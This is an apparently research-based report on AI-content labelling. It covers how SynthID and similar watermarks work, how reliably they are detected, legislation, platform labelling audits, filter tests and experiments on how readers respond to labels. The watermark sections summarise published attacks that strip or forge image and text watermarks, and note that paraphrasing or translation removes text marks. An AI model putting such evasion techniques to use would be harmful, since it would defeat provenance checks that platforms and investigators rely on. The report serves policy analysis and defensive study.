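In audio, SynthID puts the pattern into the sound wave. According to PPC Land's *Explaining SynthID*, it marks a video's frames and soundtrack separately, so Google's tool can report a watermark in ten seconds of speech and none in the pictures. That would help detect a cloned voice added to a genuine video.

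Google had watermarked more than 100 billion images and videos by May 2026, according to Tech Newsday's *Google scales AI detection efforts with AI watermarking tech SynthID* (2026). That count does not measure how often people check for the watermarks. Checking has become easier because Google has opened its detector to everyone and the detector also reads marks from several partners, according to Google DeepMind's *Google SynthID*.

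On 21 September 2026, Rijsbosch, Bekavac and colleagues (2026), in *Drowning in AI Slop*, tested how well markings survive ordinary sharing. They posted files from ten popular generators on Instagram, TikTok, X and YouTube, then downloaded those they could. The platforms had removed most of the original markings, but Google's and OpenAI's tools could still find their own companies' markings.

The Gemini files in this test carried SynthID, so it was the obvious mark to check for in the Pandan crocodile file. However, the test did not include messaging apps, so the mark may not have been intact when the file reached PUB.

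Deliberate attacks do far more damage to watermarks. Shamshad and colleagues (2025) reported that the winning team in a 2024 contest at NeurIPS, a machine-learning conference, removed 95.7% of the invisible image watermarks with almost no loss of quality. In *UnMarker*, Kassis and Hengartner (2025) attacked several research watermarks, and a detector could then find even the most resistant one only 43% of the time. Wen and colleagues (2025) tested nine audio watermarks against 22 kinds of damage, and none withstood all of them. These were mostly research systems whose code is public, so a company's secret system may do better. Still, a watermark seems likely to help catch a prankster who forwards a file, but not someone who sets out to remove the watermark.

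### How a model hides a pattern in its words

Google has watermarked text from its Gemini apps since 2024 with a method called SynthID-Text. In August 2026, Anthropic announced that new Claude models would use a version of it.

Text has no pixels to adjust, so the watermark uses the model's choice of words. Anthropic's *How Claude’s text watermark works* (2026) gives the example of a sentence that begins "The weather today was cold and". The next word could well be "overcast" or "grey", and normally a random number decides between them. Suppose the model considers them equally likely. A simplified version of SynthID-Text then works as follows:

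1. A secret key, combined with the few words before the gap, gives each candidate word a score of 0 or 1. Without the key, the scores look random.
2. The system draws two candidates at random, using the model's own probabilities.
3. The candidate with the higher score wins. If the scores are equal, chance decides.

If "overcast" scores 1 and "grey" scores 0, "grey" wins only when both draws produce it, which happens a quarter of the time. "Overcast" therefore appears 75% of the time in that sentence. After different words, the scores may favour "grey", so over many sentences each word still appears about half the time and readers notice nothing. The real method runs several rounds of this contest, which strengthens the pattern.

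The detector uses the same key to recalculate the score of every word in a text. Human writing should average about 0.5, because the writer didn't have the key. In the weather example, the chosen word averages 0.625. The model often has less choice than that, so suppose a whole watermarked text averages 0.55. The detector can distinguish 0.55 from chance more easily in a longer text, because the average for human writing stays closer to 0.5 as length increases. The table assumes a single round and a detector set to flag 1% of human texts. Lengths are in tokens, the words or word fragments that a model produces.

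| Length in tokens | Average score needed to flag a text | Watermarked texts flagged |
|---|---|---|
| 200 | 0.582 | 18% |
| 400 | 0.558 | 37% |
| 800 | 0.541 | 69% |

An older family of watermarks makes the model more likely to choose words from a secret "green list." This leaves a stronger signal but slightly changes what the model tends to write.

### How often the detector finds it

*Watermarks Without Verification* (Nemecek, Chaudhary and Ayday, 2026) tested the public version of SynthID-Text on two open-weight models, Google's Gemma and Meta's Llama. At a 1% false-alarm rate, the detector caught 39% of watermarked prose at 200 tokens and 56% to 59% at 400.

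At 200 tokens, where the EU code's marking duty begins, this detector missed about six texts in ten. It used a simple average of the scores, and Google also distributes a trained detector that may do better. At a 1% false-alarm rate, the tested detector would also wrongly flag about 100 of every 10,000 human-written texts, and a stricter setting would miss more AI text.

For computer code, the detector did little better than guessing. Code often allows only one correct next word, and most of the samples were short. Between 25% and 31% of the samples were identical with and without the watermark. Factual text has a similar problem. For example, only one word can correctly complete the title of Newton's *Principia*. A one-line lie about polling hours has almost no room for a watermark, while a long false story has plenty.

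Nemecek and colleagues found little sign that the public version of Anthropic's watermark harms a model's output. When Anthropic announced the watermark, users had complained that it would spoil Claude's writing and especially its code. On 500 prose prompts, watermarked answers differed from ordinary ones no more than two ordinary answers differed from each other. On 364 programming problems, Gemma passed slightly more tests with the watermark, while Llama passed 60.7% with it and 63.8% without.

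None of this work tests Claude or Gemini themselves, because the companies have not published their settings. According to *How Claude marks AI-generated content*, Anthropic's watermark detector is in private preview, open to some businesses and to the kinds of experts listed in the EU's code.

Outsiders also can't check whether a watermark identifies the user. Anthropic says its watermark does not. The published method doesn't either, but a company could trace a text by giving each customer a separate key and checking which one fits. Nemecek and colleagues argue that only an independent audit of the keys could settle the question, and no body yet exists to do one. Traceable text, like China's user logs, would help prosecutors but reduce users' anonymity.

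### Rewriting and forgery

Text watermarks survive light editing. Paraphrasing weakens them greatly and translation removes them, according to the studies that Nemecek and colleagues reviewed. Anthropic likewise says that replacing every word removes the mark.

Watermarks can also be forged, which may be worse for honest people because a forged mark could discredit something genuine. In *Watermark Stealing in Large Language Models*, Jovanović and colleagues (2024) imitated several green-list watermarks for under $50, with an average success rate above 80%. In *Black-Box Forgery Attacks on Semantic Watermarks for Diffusion Models*, Müller and colleagues (2025) added a type of image watermark to real photographs. A politician caught on camera could use such a forgery to claim the image was AI-made.

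Even a genuine mark shows only that a model helped produce the content. If a person writes an article and asks Claude to translate it, the translation carries the watermark because Claude chose every word. A court that treated a mark as proof of fabrication would therefore make mistakes. A missing mark also does not show that a person made the content.

### Guessing without a mark

When a file has no marking, the remaining option is a *classifier*, a program that learns from examples how AI output tends to differ from human work. It doesn't need the provider's help, but it has no fixed signal to detect. Its accuracy therefore depends on how much AI and human work differ, and that difference shrinks as models improve.

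OpenAI withdrew its text classifier in 2023 because of its low accuracy. Nemecek and colleagues note that paraphrasing can defeat such tools, which also flag non-native English writers more often than others. Journalists often report these failures as if they applied to watermarks, which work differently.

Platforms use classifiers too. Nine of the platforms in *Governance of AI-Generated Content* (2026) look for signals that the generator embedded, and Pinterest also uses a classifier for images that have none. YouTube introduced an internal detection system in May 2026. Creators can remove the labels it applies but not labels based on more reliable signals, which seems sensible because the system's detections are guesses.

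### Models that people run themselves

Whether these markings are added depends on who controls the software. SynthID marks an image after the picture is complete, while a text watermark is added as the system picks each word. A company that runs the model on its own servers controls both steps. So does a person who runs an open-weight model at home, and that person has no watermark to remove if the software never adds one.

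*On the Learnability of Watermarks for Language Models* (Gu et al., 2024) showed that a model can be trained to produce watermarked text without a special step during generation, but that further training on ordinary text can remove this ability. Since people routinely retrain open-weight models for their own purposes, the watermark could disappear even if nobody meant to remove it.

A law could require developers to add a watermark before release, and it would probably catch some careless users. It would do little about models that people have already downloaded.

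### What legislators have asked for

Some bills require more than any of these techniques can do. Fábrega, Bhattacharya and colleagues (2026), in *AI Watermarking*, coded 43 bills and laws, dated January 2022 to the start of January 2025, from the US Congress, 18 American states and the EU. Only seven became law, and most of the rest lapsed when a legislative session ended.

Of the 43 documents, 26 require people who use AI to disclose it, most often in election material, and 14 require model providers to do so. The user rules differ from the offences that punish falsehood because they require labelling. Seven documents also forbid removing a disclosure, and ten call for official standards. Many documents fall into more than one group.

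Fábrega and colleagues found that all 14 provider bills cover a model's outputs so broadly that literal compliance could be impossible. A chatbot asked for a single vowel has five possible answers, which leaves almost no room to hide a watermark, and a chatbot asked for the opening sentence of *Moby-Dick* has only one right answer. Researchers therefore guarantee a watermark only under certain conditions, such as when the text is long enough.

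Several bills have more specific problems:

- Only two of the 14 mention how anyone would detect a hidden marking. Under the others, a provider could in principle comply with a watermark that nobody can read.
- Some require disclosures to be as hard to remove as is technically feasible. Taken literally, this could mean a visible mark that covers the whole picture.
- Some demand the date, time and name of the tool. A text watermark can usually carry only a few bits of information, much less than that.
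- A ban on removing disclosures could apply to someone who compresses a photo, or to a researcher who tests how well watermarks survive. Only an Ohio bill requires an intention to conceal that AI made the content.

The impossibility argument is right about the wording, but regulators and courts rarely read a statute so literally. The EU, for example, has already narrowed its duty through the Commission's guidelines and the code of practice. Detailed guidance can therefore narrow a broad statute, and a bill that doesn't provide for it leaves judges to do the narrowing. The user rules have a similar defect, since 17 of the 43 documents cover any use of AI, which could include the automatic enhancement in a phone camera.

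### Which generators mark their output

In early 2025, before the EU's marking duty applied, Rijsbosch, van Dijck and Kollnig made images with 50 widely used systems, checked each company's documents and ran the available detectors (*Adoption of Watermarking Measures for AI-Generated content*, 2025). Nineteen systems (38%) used some machine-readable marking, including five that marked only some of their images.

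| Type of system | Systems tested | Systems with a marking |
|---|---|---|
| Companies that use their own model | 10 | 8 |
| Apps connected to another company's model | 15 | 6 |
| Models and tools hosted on the Hugging Face website | 10 | 2 |
| Apps that do not reveal whose model they use | 15 | 3 |

The table suggests that marking gets lost between the model's developer and the customer. Two open-model developers, Stability AI and Black Forest Labs, supported an invisible watermark, but many apps built on their models lacked it. Only nine of the 50 systems put a visible mark on the picture, and five of those let users remove it, in some cases for a fee.

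The biggest tools now do much better. In the September 2026 test on social networks, 15 of the 17 generated files carried a machine-readable signal. But the test covered only ten popular tools, including ChatGPT, Gemini and Grok, so it doesn't show whether the small apps that performed worst in 2025 have improved. Nobody appears to have repeated the larger audit since the law took effect.

Companies must also supply a way to read their markings, and they are further behind on this. Indicator, a publication on online deception, ran 243 tests of companies' own detectors in August 2026. According to Indicator's *AI generators are now required to offer detection tools*, only one company's detector recognised every image made by that company's own tool, and seven providers had no dedicated public detector. Some of those seven may not yet have been breaking EU law, which gave existing systems until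 December to comply.

### What platforms do with the marks

Indicator published 516 AI-made posts on five platforms in October 2025 and reported that the platforms correctly labelled 169 of them. Its *AI labeling is still very much a work in progress* describes a second audit, in March 2026, which used more than 200 images and videos made with Google, Meta and OpenAI tools. The table lists these results alongside the September 2026 uploads by Rijsbosch, Bekavac and colleagues.

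| Platform | Labelled in March 2026 | Labelled in September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| LinkedIn | 67% | Not tested |
| Pinterest | 67% | Not tested |
| YouTube | About 50% | 5 of 8 |
| TikTok | About a third | 10 of 17 |
| Instagram | 15 of 105 | 14 of 17 |
| X | Not tested | 7 of 17 |

The improvement on Instagram looks too large to be due to chance, but the tests used different tools and the later samples are very small. Instagram and YouTube also make some labels hard to find by putting them in the post's description, one or two clicks away.

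Results can vary even for the same company's files. According to IPTC's *AI disclosure on social media*, YouTube labelled everything from OpenAI in March but missed the OpenAI video in September. Instagram recognised some Meta AI images that LinkedIn, TikTok and YouTube did not. Meta owns Instagram, so a platform may be better at detecting its own company's markings.

But uploading clean files is an easy test. In late August 2026, Rijsbosch, Bekavac and colleagues also collected 10,722 existing posts from the four platforms, using search words such as "war" and "flood" and a few AI terms. Three of the researchers examined 500 of the posts by hand. Among the 400 found with the risk-related words, they identified 43 deepfakes as the EU defines them, of which 14 (33%) carried one of the platform's AI labels. With so small a sample, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from a fifth to nearly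 a half.

The 33% rate in this sample is about half the rate for the clean uploads. The posts had probably come from a wider range of tools, some may have lost their markings on the way, and some dated back to August 2023. On Instagram and TikTok, creators had added about 40% of the labels in the full collection. People who label their own deepfakes are probably not trying to fool anyone, so the rate for deceptive posts is likely lower than 33%.

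The researchers called something fake only when they saw clear visual evidence, so they may have missed the most convincing fakes. They saw no clear sign of AI in five posts that the platform had labelled. The deepfakes they found across the whole sample had a median of 160,000 views, and some showed invented war footage.

Regulators can't use the EU's public database of moderation decisions to work out how often any platform labels AI content. Platforms must report their decisions to the database, and *When Is Content "AI-Generated Enough"?* (Sekwenz, 2026) counted 153 million entries under "synthetic media" up to late April 2026. About 130 million were removals and only 1.4 million were labels. Facebook and Instagram filed nearly all of the entries. The category does not establish that a platform acted because the content was synthetic, and platforms may label many posts without reporting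 it.

### What filters let through

To test a filter, auditors ask a system for something false and record whether it complies. The best-known tests date from 2024 and 2025, and developers have since replaced most of the models tested.

In *Fake Image Factories* (2024), the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, sent four image generators 160 requests for election disinformation and got it 41% of the time. *Attack of the Voice Clones*, its test of six voice-cloning tools the same year, produced convincing fakes of politicians in 193 of 240 attempts. ElevenLabs, whose software made the fake Biden call, did best because it blocked the voices of American and British politicians, though it still cloned some European ones.

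In October 2025, NewsGuard, a company that rates news sources, asked OpenAI's Sora for videos of 20 false claims, and Sora produced videos for 16 of them.

NewsGuard also tests chatbots with false claims from the news, some phrased as neutral questions and some as requests for propaganda. In August 2025, ten leading chatbots repeated the false claims 35% of the time, up from 18% a year earlier. Over the same year, the share of questions they declined to answer fell from 31% to zero. A regulator who counted only refusals would have missed the rise in repeated false claims.

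AI assistants also make errors when users ask honest questions. For *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (European Broadcasting Union and BBC, 2025), journalists in 18 countries assessed about 3,000 answers about the news and found at least one significant problem in 45% of them. That figure includes poor sourcing as well as false statements, so it is not a hallucination rate.

These tests show that a filter can fail, but not how often it fails when ordinary people try to deceive others. The auditors wrote prompts to find weaknesses, and real deceivers may be less skilled or more persistent. The tests also don't count the lawful requests that a filter refuses, so a system that refused everything would get a perfect score.

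A filter may have little basis for judging whether a requested image would spread false information. In the 2025 study of 50 generators, researchers asked for a "deep fake photograph" of Donald Trump in a McDonald's, and only a few systems refused. Trump had served customers at a McDonald's in Pennsylvania during the 2024 campaign, so a caption saying he had been there would have been true even though the picture was fabricated.

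### Action against companies

China has taken the clearest action so far against AI companies for missing labels. In April 2026, its internet regulator announced that three apps owned by ByteDance, the founder of TikTok, had broken the labelling rules: Jianying, the Chinese version of the video editor CapCut; Maoxiang, a chatbot; and Jimeng, an image and video generator. TechNode reported that local regulators were to summon the companies for interviews, order corrections, issue warnings and hold the responsible staff to account. It did not mention a fine.

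CapCut files in the September 2026 test had signed metadata and a visible watermark. It is unclear whether this resulted from the regulator's action, because the researchers have no earlier test to compare it with and CapCut may follow different rules outside China.

Other regulators have had little chance to impose penalties. The EU's marking duty began to apply to older systems only on 2 December, South Korea is still in the fine-free period it promised, and India's rules include no fines. So the lack of penalties in these three places doesn't show that companies are complying or that regulators are failing.

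The number of companies to supervise seems manageable at first, since the EU's code has about 190 signatories while billions of people can use generative AI. China's regulator acted against thousands of accounts in its February campaign but only three apps in April, and one correction to Jimeng changes every picture it makes afterwards. Checking a company also takes little work, as a test of four platforms needed 17 files and a day's wait.

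But signatories are only some of the companies with a duty, and nobody has published a count of the firms that have this duty because they build apps on other companies' models. In the 2025 audit, the researchers checked the provider's location for 40 systems, and only three came from an EU country.

The EU's division of work makes this harder because its strongest regulator, the AI Office, oversees the companies that need it least. Eight of the ten image generators of the kind it oversees already marked their output in 2025, while national authorities are responsible for most small apps. By March 2026, only eight of the 27 member states had told the Commission which office would be their single point of contact, according to the Chinese business outlet Yicai, citing a European Parliament briefing. Some of the others may have regulators at work without having filed the notice.

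## Experiments on how people respond to AI labels

Even if platforms labelled every AI-made post, the labels would reduce harm only if people noticed them and then believed or shared less false information. Researchers have tested this in randomised experiments, where chance decides who sees a label, so any clear difference between the groups must come from the label. Most of these experiments were online surveys run before August 2026, when the EU's labelling duties began to apply.

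### Belief in labelled posts

In *Labeling AI-generated media online* (2025), Wittenberg, Epstein and colleagues showed 3,223 Americans one social media post each in October 2023. Every post contained an AI-made image that journalists or fact-checkers had identified as misleading. Some participants saw no label, and the others saw one of four labels below the image. The "AI-Generated" label explained that the post contained media made with artificial intelligence. Other labels were headed "Manipulated" or "False". After a short unrelated task, participants rated how much they believed the post's claim.

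The "AI-Generated" label lowered belief by 0.14 standard deviations. A standard deviation measures how widely people's answers vary. If the answers follow a bell curve, a drop of 0.14 moves the average person from the middle of the unlabelled group to about its 44th percentile. "Manipulated" lowered belief by 0.27 and "False" by 0.23, and either drop moves the average person to about the 40th percentile. The effects were modest, and many people still believed the labelled posts.

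Pawelczyk, Dimmery and Yan, in *Implied Authenticity Effect?* (2026), found a larger effect in Germany. In April 2025 they showed 877 Instagram users twelve posts each, six with AI-made or AI-altered images and six with real news photographs. One group saw the label "AI-generated" on three of the six AI images. Participants rated, on a scale from 0 to 100, whether the event in each picture had taken place. The label lowered their ratings by about 9 points, or 0.27 standard deviations, nearly twice the American figure for the same label wording.

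The mixture of real and AI images may explain part of the difference. *EEG and Eye-Tracking Evidence That AI Disclosure Shapes Face Evaluation* (2026) describes an earlier experiment by Jakesch and colleagues, in which people read identical human-written Airbnb profiles attributed either to AI or to a person. The AI attribution lowered trust only when participants thought they were looking at a mixture of both kinds. Social media feeds are mixtures, so experiments with a single post could underestimate a label's effect. But age or timing could also explain part of the difference, because the German participants were young, with an average age of 31, and took part at least 16 months after the Americans.

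Labels on text have a similar effect on belief. *AI labeling reduces the perceived accuracy of online content* (2025) used a random sample of British adults, which represents the public better than the paid volunteers in most of these studies. When an article had an AI label, readers rated it as less accurate and were less interested in its subject. The label did not change their support for the policy in the article or make them more distrustful in general.

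### True content that AI helped to make

The American experiments used only misleading images, so lower belief was always an improvement. A duty to disclose AI use also covers accurate content, for which lower belief is not an improvement.

In a 2024 experiment, Altay and Gilardi labelled news headlines as AI-generated for 4,976 people in the United States and Britain. The label made people rate headlines as less accurate and made them less willing to share them, whether the headline was true or false and whether a person or an AI had written it. The effect was about a third as large as that of a "False" label. Participants took "AI-generated" to mean that AI had written the whole story without human supervision, not that the story was false.

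If most labelled content is true, a label that slightly lowers belief in all of it will make readers doubt more true items than false ones. Suppose 1,000 headlines have an AI label, 50 of them are false, and the label makes a reader stop believing 3% of the true headlines and 3% of the false ones. The reader then avoids believing 1.5 false headlines but wrongly doubts 28.5 true ones. The label could still be worthwhile if the false headlines are dangerous, but it does not make the reader better at telling true from false.

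Two newer studies paired AI images with true and false claims. *The Unintended Consequences of Labeling AI-Generated Media Online*, with 11,044 participants, found that labels lowered belief in political news posts and willingness to share them, even when the claims were true. *That's another doom I haven't thought about* (2025) reports a survey of 1,354 people in which labels reduced belief in false claims illustrated with AI images, as intended. The labels also made people more hesitant to believe true claims illustrated with AI images.

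Lin and Zhang had GPT-4 write eight social media posts about food safety and disease, half of them accurate, and placed a red AI notice above some of them, according to ScienceBlog's *AI Disclosure Labels Reduce Trust in True Science Posts*. Among more than 400 participants, the notice lowered the credibility of accurate posts and raised that of false ones, as The Debrief also reported. The experiment used only four false posts, so the result may depend on what those posts claimed, and the larger studies of images found the opposite effect on false claims.

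### Sharing and liking

A label can make people doubt a post without discouraging them from sharing it. Wittenberg and colleagues found that the "AI-Generated" label changed people's stated willingness to share by 0.04 standard deviations in the October 2023 experiment and by 0.07 in a second experiment that December with 4,356 people. Neither change was distinguishable from zero. The three October labels that did not mention AI, including "Manipulated" and "False", all reduced people's willingness to share.

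People share posts for reasons other than accuracy, such as humour or relevance to their own lives, and a funny picture is still funny with an AI label. Labels did make people less willing to share in the studies of headlines and political news posts, perhaps because people share news to inform others.

*Made with AI* (Carney, Riveros and Tully, 2024) examined what people do, not only what they say they would do, by comparing TikTok posts from before and after the platform began to require creators to disclose AI content. The data covered about 1.14 million posts from 8,650 accounts, and disclosure reduced likes by 7–8%, according to the marketing newsletter Science Says. Other things on TikTok may have changed over the same period, but eight randomised experiments also found that disclosure reduces engagement.

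The fall in likes has little to do with falsehood. Carney and colleagues found that disclosure weakened viewers' sense of personal connection with the creator, partly because the creator seemed to have made less effort. It did not matter whether viewers doubted the quality or disliked AI in general. The fall is therefore weak evidence that labels protect people from deception. It also gives honest creators a reason to hide their use of AI, as in Wu and colleagues' model of disclosure.

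Simple comparisons of labelled and unlabelled videos give different results. *AI-Generated Algorithmic Virality* (2025) found no significant difference in engagement between labelled and unlabelled AI videos on TikTok, while Kuipers (2025), a TU Delft thesis, found that labelled TikTok videos had a higher median number of views. These comparisons cannot isolate the effect of a label, because creators who label their videos may differ in audience or skill.

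### Persuasion

Some AI-made political content makes arguments without fabricating an event. *Labeling messages as AI-generated does not reduce their persuasive effects* (Gallegos, Shani and colleagues, 2026) reports a 2024 experiment in which 1,601 Americans received an AI-written message about one of four policies, such as whether colleges may pay student athletes. The researchers told some participants that an "expert AI model" had written the message, told others that a human policy expert had, and did not tell the rest who wrote it.

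On average, the messages moved people's support for a policy by 9.7 points on a 100-point scale. The AI label changed this effect by 0.1 points compared with no label. Given the statistical uncertainty, the label could have removed at most about 1.7 of the 9.7 points. Participants noticed the label, since about 95% of those shown it believed that AI had written the message. The label also had no significant effect on how accurate they thought the message was or on whether they would share it.

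This is good evidence that an AI label does not stop people from accepting an argument, but that may not mean the label failed. Gallegos and colleagues had corrected the factual errors in the messages, and a sound argument is just as sound if a machine wrote it. The label also used the word "expert", which made it more flattering than anything a law requires. The finding matters most for organised campaigns that use AI to produce large numbers of plausible arguments and post them under invented names. A label on each message would do little to reduce their influence, and most user offences would not make the wording of the messages unlawful.

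### Videos that people know are fake

A viewer who knows that a video of a confession is fake has no reason to believe the confession. Clark and Lewandowsky (2026), in *The continued influence of AI-generated deepfake videos despite transparency warnings*, tested whether people disregard such a video after a warning. They ran three experiments, with 175, 275 and 223 participants, between November 2022 and September 2024.

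In the first two experiments, a fictional local official appeared to admit on hidden camera to taking a bribe. In the third, a fictional vegan influencer admitted to eating meat. Some participants first read a specific warning that the video "has been identified and flagged as a deepfake video". In the second experiment, others read only a generic warning that deepfakes exist. The researchers also filmed genuine versions with actors and, for the bribery story, a control version in which noise covered the incriminating words.

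The table shows the percentage of participants in the second and third experiments who thought the person was guilty and cited the video as a reason.

| Video | No warning | Generic warning | Specific warning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bribe, deepfake | 86% | 62% | 47% |
| Bribe, genuine | 90% | 82% | 66% |
| Eating meat, deepfake | 88% | Not tested | 56% |
| Eating meat, genuine | 83% | Not tested | 79% |

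The specific warning considerably reduced the deepfake's influence, but about half of the participants still relied on the video, compared with 10% of those who saw the control version of the bribery video. This was only partly because some of them doubted the warning. In each experiment, between 45% and 54% of the participants who accepted that the video was fake still used it to judge the person guilty.

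The table also shows the effect of mistaken labels. When the researchers attached the specific warning to the genuine bribery video, the percentage of participants who relied on it fell from 90% to 66%. The genuine video about eating meat had a much smaller drop. A platform that wrongly labels real footage could therefore help a guilty politician.

These groups had only 34 to 60 people each, so the exact percentages are uncertain. The fictional setting is a bigger problem because, as Clark and Lewandowsky acknowledge, some participants may have answered as they would about a film, where viewers know the murder is staged but still think the character is guilty.

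In the first experiment of *Credibility attacks do not enhance the impact of deepfake warnings* (Spearing, Norgard and colleagues, 2026), 1,250 British participants read a briefing about a hit-and-run crash. Most then watched a deepfake in which a supposed witness accused a politician, while a control group read only the briefing. Half of the viewers first learned that someone had flagged the video as a deepfake and that its content was "likely to be false". The warning clearly reduced their belief in the politician's guilt, but they still thought him guiltier than the control group did. Some of this remaining influence may be reasonable, since "likely to be false" leaves a chance that the accusation is true.

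The same problem affects real elections if a label appears only after the damage is done. Petrova (2026), in *Deepfake videos degrade political reputations even when viewers realize they are fake*, describes a study in *Communication Research* that found deepfakes reduced support for the politicians they targeted even when viewers suspected a fake. Fact-checks did not fully repair the harm.

Viewers also have to trust whoever applies the label. *Deepfake detection with and without content warnings* (2023) found that a warning did not help people see a deepfake's flaws for themselves. In the bribery and influencer experiments, most people who recognised the deepfake mentioned something in the video, such as a visual defect, and fewer than half mentioned the warning. As deepfakes improve, viewers will have fewer defects to notice and will depend more on the label.

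### Posts without a label

Labeling some posts may also lead readers to conclude that the others are genuine, which researchers call the *implied authenticity effect*. Pennycook and colleagues found a similar effect for news headlines in 2020. Fact-checkers' warnings lowered the perceived accuracy of false headlines by about 3.2 points out of 100 and raised that of headlines without a warning by about 1.1. This gain persists even when researchers tell participants how they chose which items to label, according to the review in *EEG and Eye-Tracking Evidence That AI Disclosure Shapes Face Evaluation*.

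Pawelczyk and colleagues designed their German experiment to measure this effect for AI images. People who had seen labels on some posts rated the unlabelled ones about 1.9 points out of 100 more authentic, a fifth of the label's direct effect. Ratings of real photographs rose by 2.4 points, which made them more accurate, because the events shown had happened. Ratings of unlabelled AI images rose by 1.1 points, too little to distinguish from zero in a study of this size.

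The numbers allow a rough estimate of whether incomplete labelling does more harm than good. When Rijsbosch and colleagues checked posts on four platforms in 2026, about a third of the deepfakes they found had a label. If labelled fakes lose 9.1 points and unlabelled fakes gain 1.9, the higher of the two estimates, then the average fake loses

(1/3 × 9.1) − (2/3 × 1.9) ≈ 1.8 points

On these figures, labels reduce average belief in fakes if more than about one fake in six is labeled. This estimate assumes that the side effect is the same size whatever share of fakes is labeled, but the experiment tested only one share, with three out of six fakes labeled.

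The average also doesn't show who benefits. A prankster who uses a popular app is more likely to get a label and lose credibility, while someone who deliberately uses an unmarked model gets the small gain. *That's another doom I haven't thought about* found a similar effect with human-made pictures. After seeing labels on AI images, people became more likely to believe false claims that came with those pictures. A law on AI labels could therefore make a real photograph with a false caption slightly more convincing.

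In the 2020 experiments, a "Verified" label on true headlines removed the unwanted gain in credibility for headlines without warnings, because readers no longer treated a missing warning as a sign of approval. The nearest equivalent for photographs is a signed record from the camera, but most genuine pictures will lack one for years.

### "AI-generated" or "misleading"

The EU's labelling duty concerns how content was made, but a label could instead warn that the content may mislead. In a December 2023 experiment, Wittenberg and colleagues compared the two kinds of label and a combination of both. The combined label, which identified the image as AI-generated and warned that it could mislead, lowered belief by 0.34 standard deviations. Each wording also reduced belief on its own, and combining them had no effect beyond the sum of the two.

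Pawelczyk and colleagues found no difference in Germany between the labels "AI-generated" and "Misleading", each of which lowered perceived authenticity by about 9 points. However, the "Misleading" label also included a sentence explaining that AI had generated the media, so the experiment can't show what a warning would do without that information.

The evidence on sharing favours warnings about a post's content over labels on its origin. But warnings, unlike origin labels, require someone to decide which posts are misleading. They can also be wrongly applied. Sekwenz cites a study of Covid-19 warnings on TikTok in which 37% of the videos examined had a warning although their information was harmless.

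In experiments at Copenhagen Business School, engagement with identical posts fell when researchers labelled them as AI-generated, and fell significantly less when they labelled them as AI-enhanced. The EU's code of practice provides separate icons for fully generated and partly modified content, so a creator who has a choice will prefer the second icon.

### Whether origin matters

In *Beyond "AI-Generated" Labels*, Germani and Spitale (2026) argue that a label showing where content came from doesn't show whether it is true, since a person can write a harmful lie without AI and an AI system can produce an accurate health leaflet. They write that visible labels encourage readers to treat "synthetic" as "deceptive" and to be less careful when they see no label. Labels also hide how people use AI in their work. In one of their examples, a newsroom uses AI to transcribe interviews, summarise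 documents and suggest headlines, while editors check and rewrite everything, so it is unclear which of these steps a label on the article would refer to.

They would prefer that authors briefly state what AI did and who checked the result, and that people be taught to judge evidence and recognise manipulation. They accept that such statements cannot cover billions of posts. The proposal also depends on honesty, since someone who fabricates a confession won't describe how they made it.

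The experiments support much of their argument about text. Readers gave lower ratings to headlines labeled as AI-generated, whether the headlines were true or false, and a sentence's origin does not determine whether it is accurate. The EU's exemption for text reviewed by an editor partly addresses the newsroom objection.

Their argument is weaker for pictures and recordings that people present as evidence. If someone offers an AI-generated picture as a photograph of a crocodile in a reservoir, the picture is not evidence of a crocodile, though there could still be one there. An origin label is therefore relevant to truth whenever the content's value depends on a camera or microphone having recorded it.

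Origin information can also help people who never see a label. Germani and Spitale accept that watermarks can help platforms find networks of automated accounts and help forensic analysts trace a deepfake to a particular model. At Pandan Reservoir, a readable watermark would have helped the officials at PUB even if every reader in the phone group had ignored a label. These uses support the provider's duty to mark content and supply a detector more than the deployer's duty to display a notice. The experiments tested ordinary readers, however, so they don't show how much time or accuracy investigators would gain.

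### From surveys to real feeds

Survey participants have agreed to pay attention, and researchers usually drop those who fail an attention check. Even so, some of the Americans who saw the small banner under an image admitted that they had missed it at first. People who scroll quickly through a feed will probably miss it more often, especially where a platform puts the label one or two clicks away, so Wittenberg and colleagues expect smaller effects there. They also measured intentions to share, which may not match what people do.

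Researchers can make experiments more realistic with a simulated feed, where participants scroll, like and share, with labels placed on posts at random. They can also experiment on live platforms, where users may not know that a study is taking place. Live experiments capture natural behaviour but give researchers little control over who sees what (*Open Platform Field Experiments*, 2026). Platforms could randomise their own labels, which would allow both natural behaviour and control over who sees a label.

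None of these experiments followed people long enough to measure *habituation*, when people stop noticing or reacting to something they see often. Participants in Germany saw three labels in about ten minutes, while a heavy user of social media could see thousands in a year. Wittenberg and colleagues cite earlier research suggesting that labels lose some of their effect with repetition. Familiarity could also reduce the penalty on true content, since people who know that AI can tidy up a sentence may stop assuming that it wrote the whole story.

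The side effect on unlabelled posts could instead grow once the law requires labels. In the experiments, participants had no particular reason to expect a label on every AI image. People who know that labels are mandatory may be more inclined to take a missing one as proof that a picture is genuine, so a deceiver with an unmarked model could gain more than the experiments suggest.

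## Surveys and field studies of self-censorship and over-blocking

Researchers can measure whether a label reduces a post's likes because the post stays online. It is harder to measure lawful speech that never appears because its author feared the police or a chatbot refused to help. Researchers have to look for traces of it in surveys, deleted posts, court records and tests of chatbots.

### Speech that people hold back

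In a survey published in 2017, the legal scholar Jonathon Penney asked internet users how they would react to hypothetical situations, including a new law against cyberbullying, government surveillance online, and a legal notice about something they had posted. He found signs of a chilling effect in each case, and the personal notice and the surveillance had the largest effects. The notice's large effect fits the research on deterrence, since a letter addressed to one person makes punishment seem more likely than a statute does. But people may not act as they say they would.

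On 30 June 2020, China's legislature imposed a national security law on Hong Kong that punishes speech the government considers secessionist or seditious. Wang and Mayer (2022), in *Self-Censorship Under Law*, studied how Twitter users there behaved by checking in 2021 whether tweets archived in 2019 were still online. They compared Hong Kong users with a random sample of Twitter users and with users in Tokyo, Taipei and New York. Hong Kong users were more than twice as likely as the random sample to have deleted old posts, and over a third more likely to have deleted their accounts or made them private. They also posted less and less about topics that mainland Chinese platforms censor.

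The deletions are the stronger evidence. Political tweets might have become rarer anyway once the 2019 protests ended, but the end of a protest gives few people a reason to delete old tweets about it. The study can't separate the effect of the law's wording from the effect of its enforcement, since police arrested at least 100 people in the first six months. A typical false-information offence is much less frightening than a national security law, so its effect is probably smaller.

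Wang and Mayer also describe an earlier study of Turkey, where the government arrested thousands of people after a failed coup in 2016, many for what they had posted. Turkish users then deleted old tweets in large numbers and wrote less about some political topics. This happened before Turkey made disinformation an offence, so fear of a government can lead people to censor themselves without any new law on falsehood.

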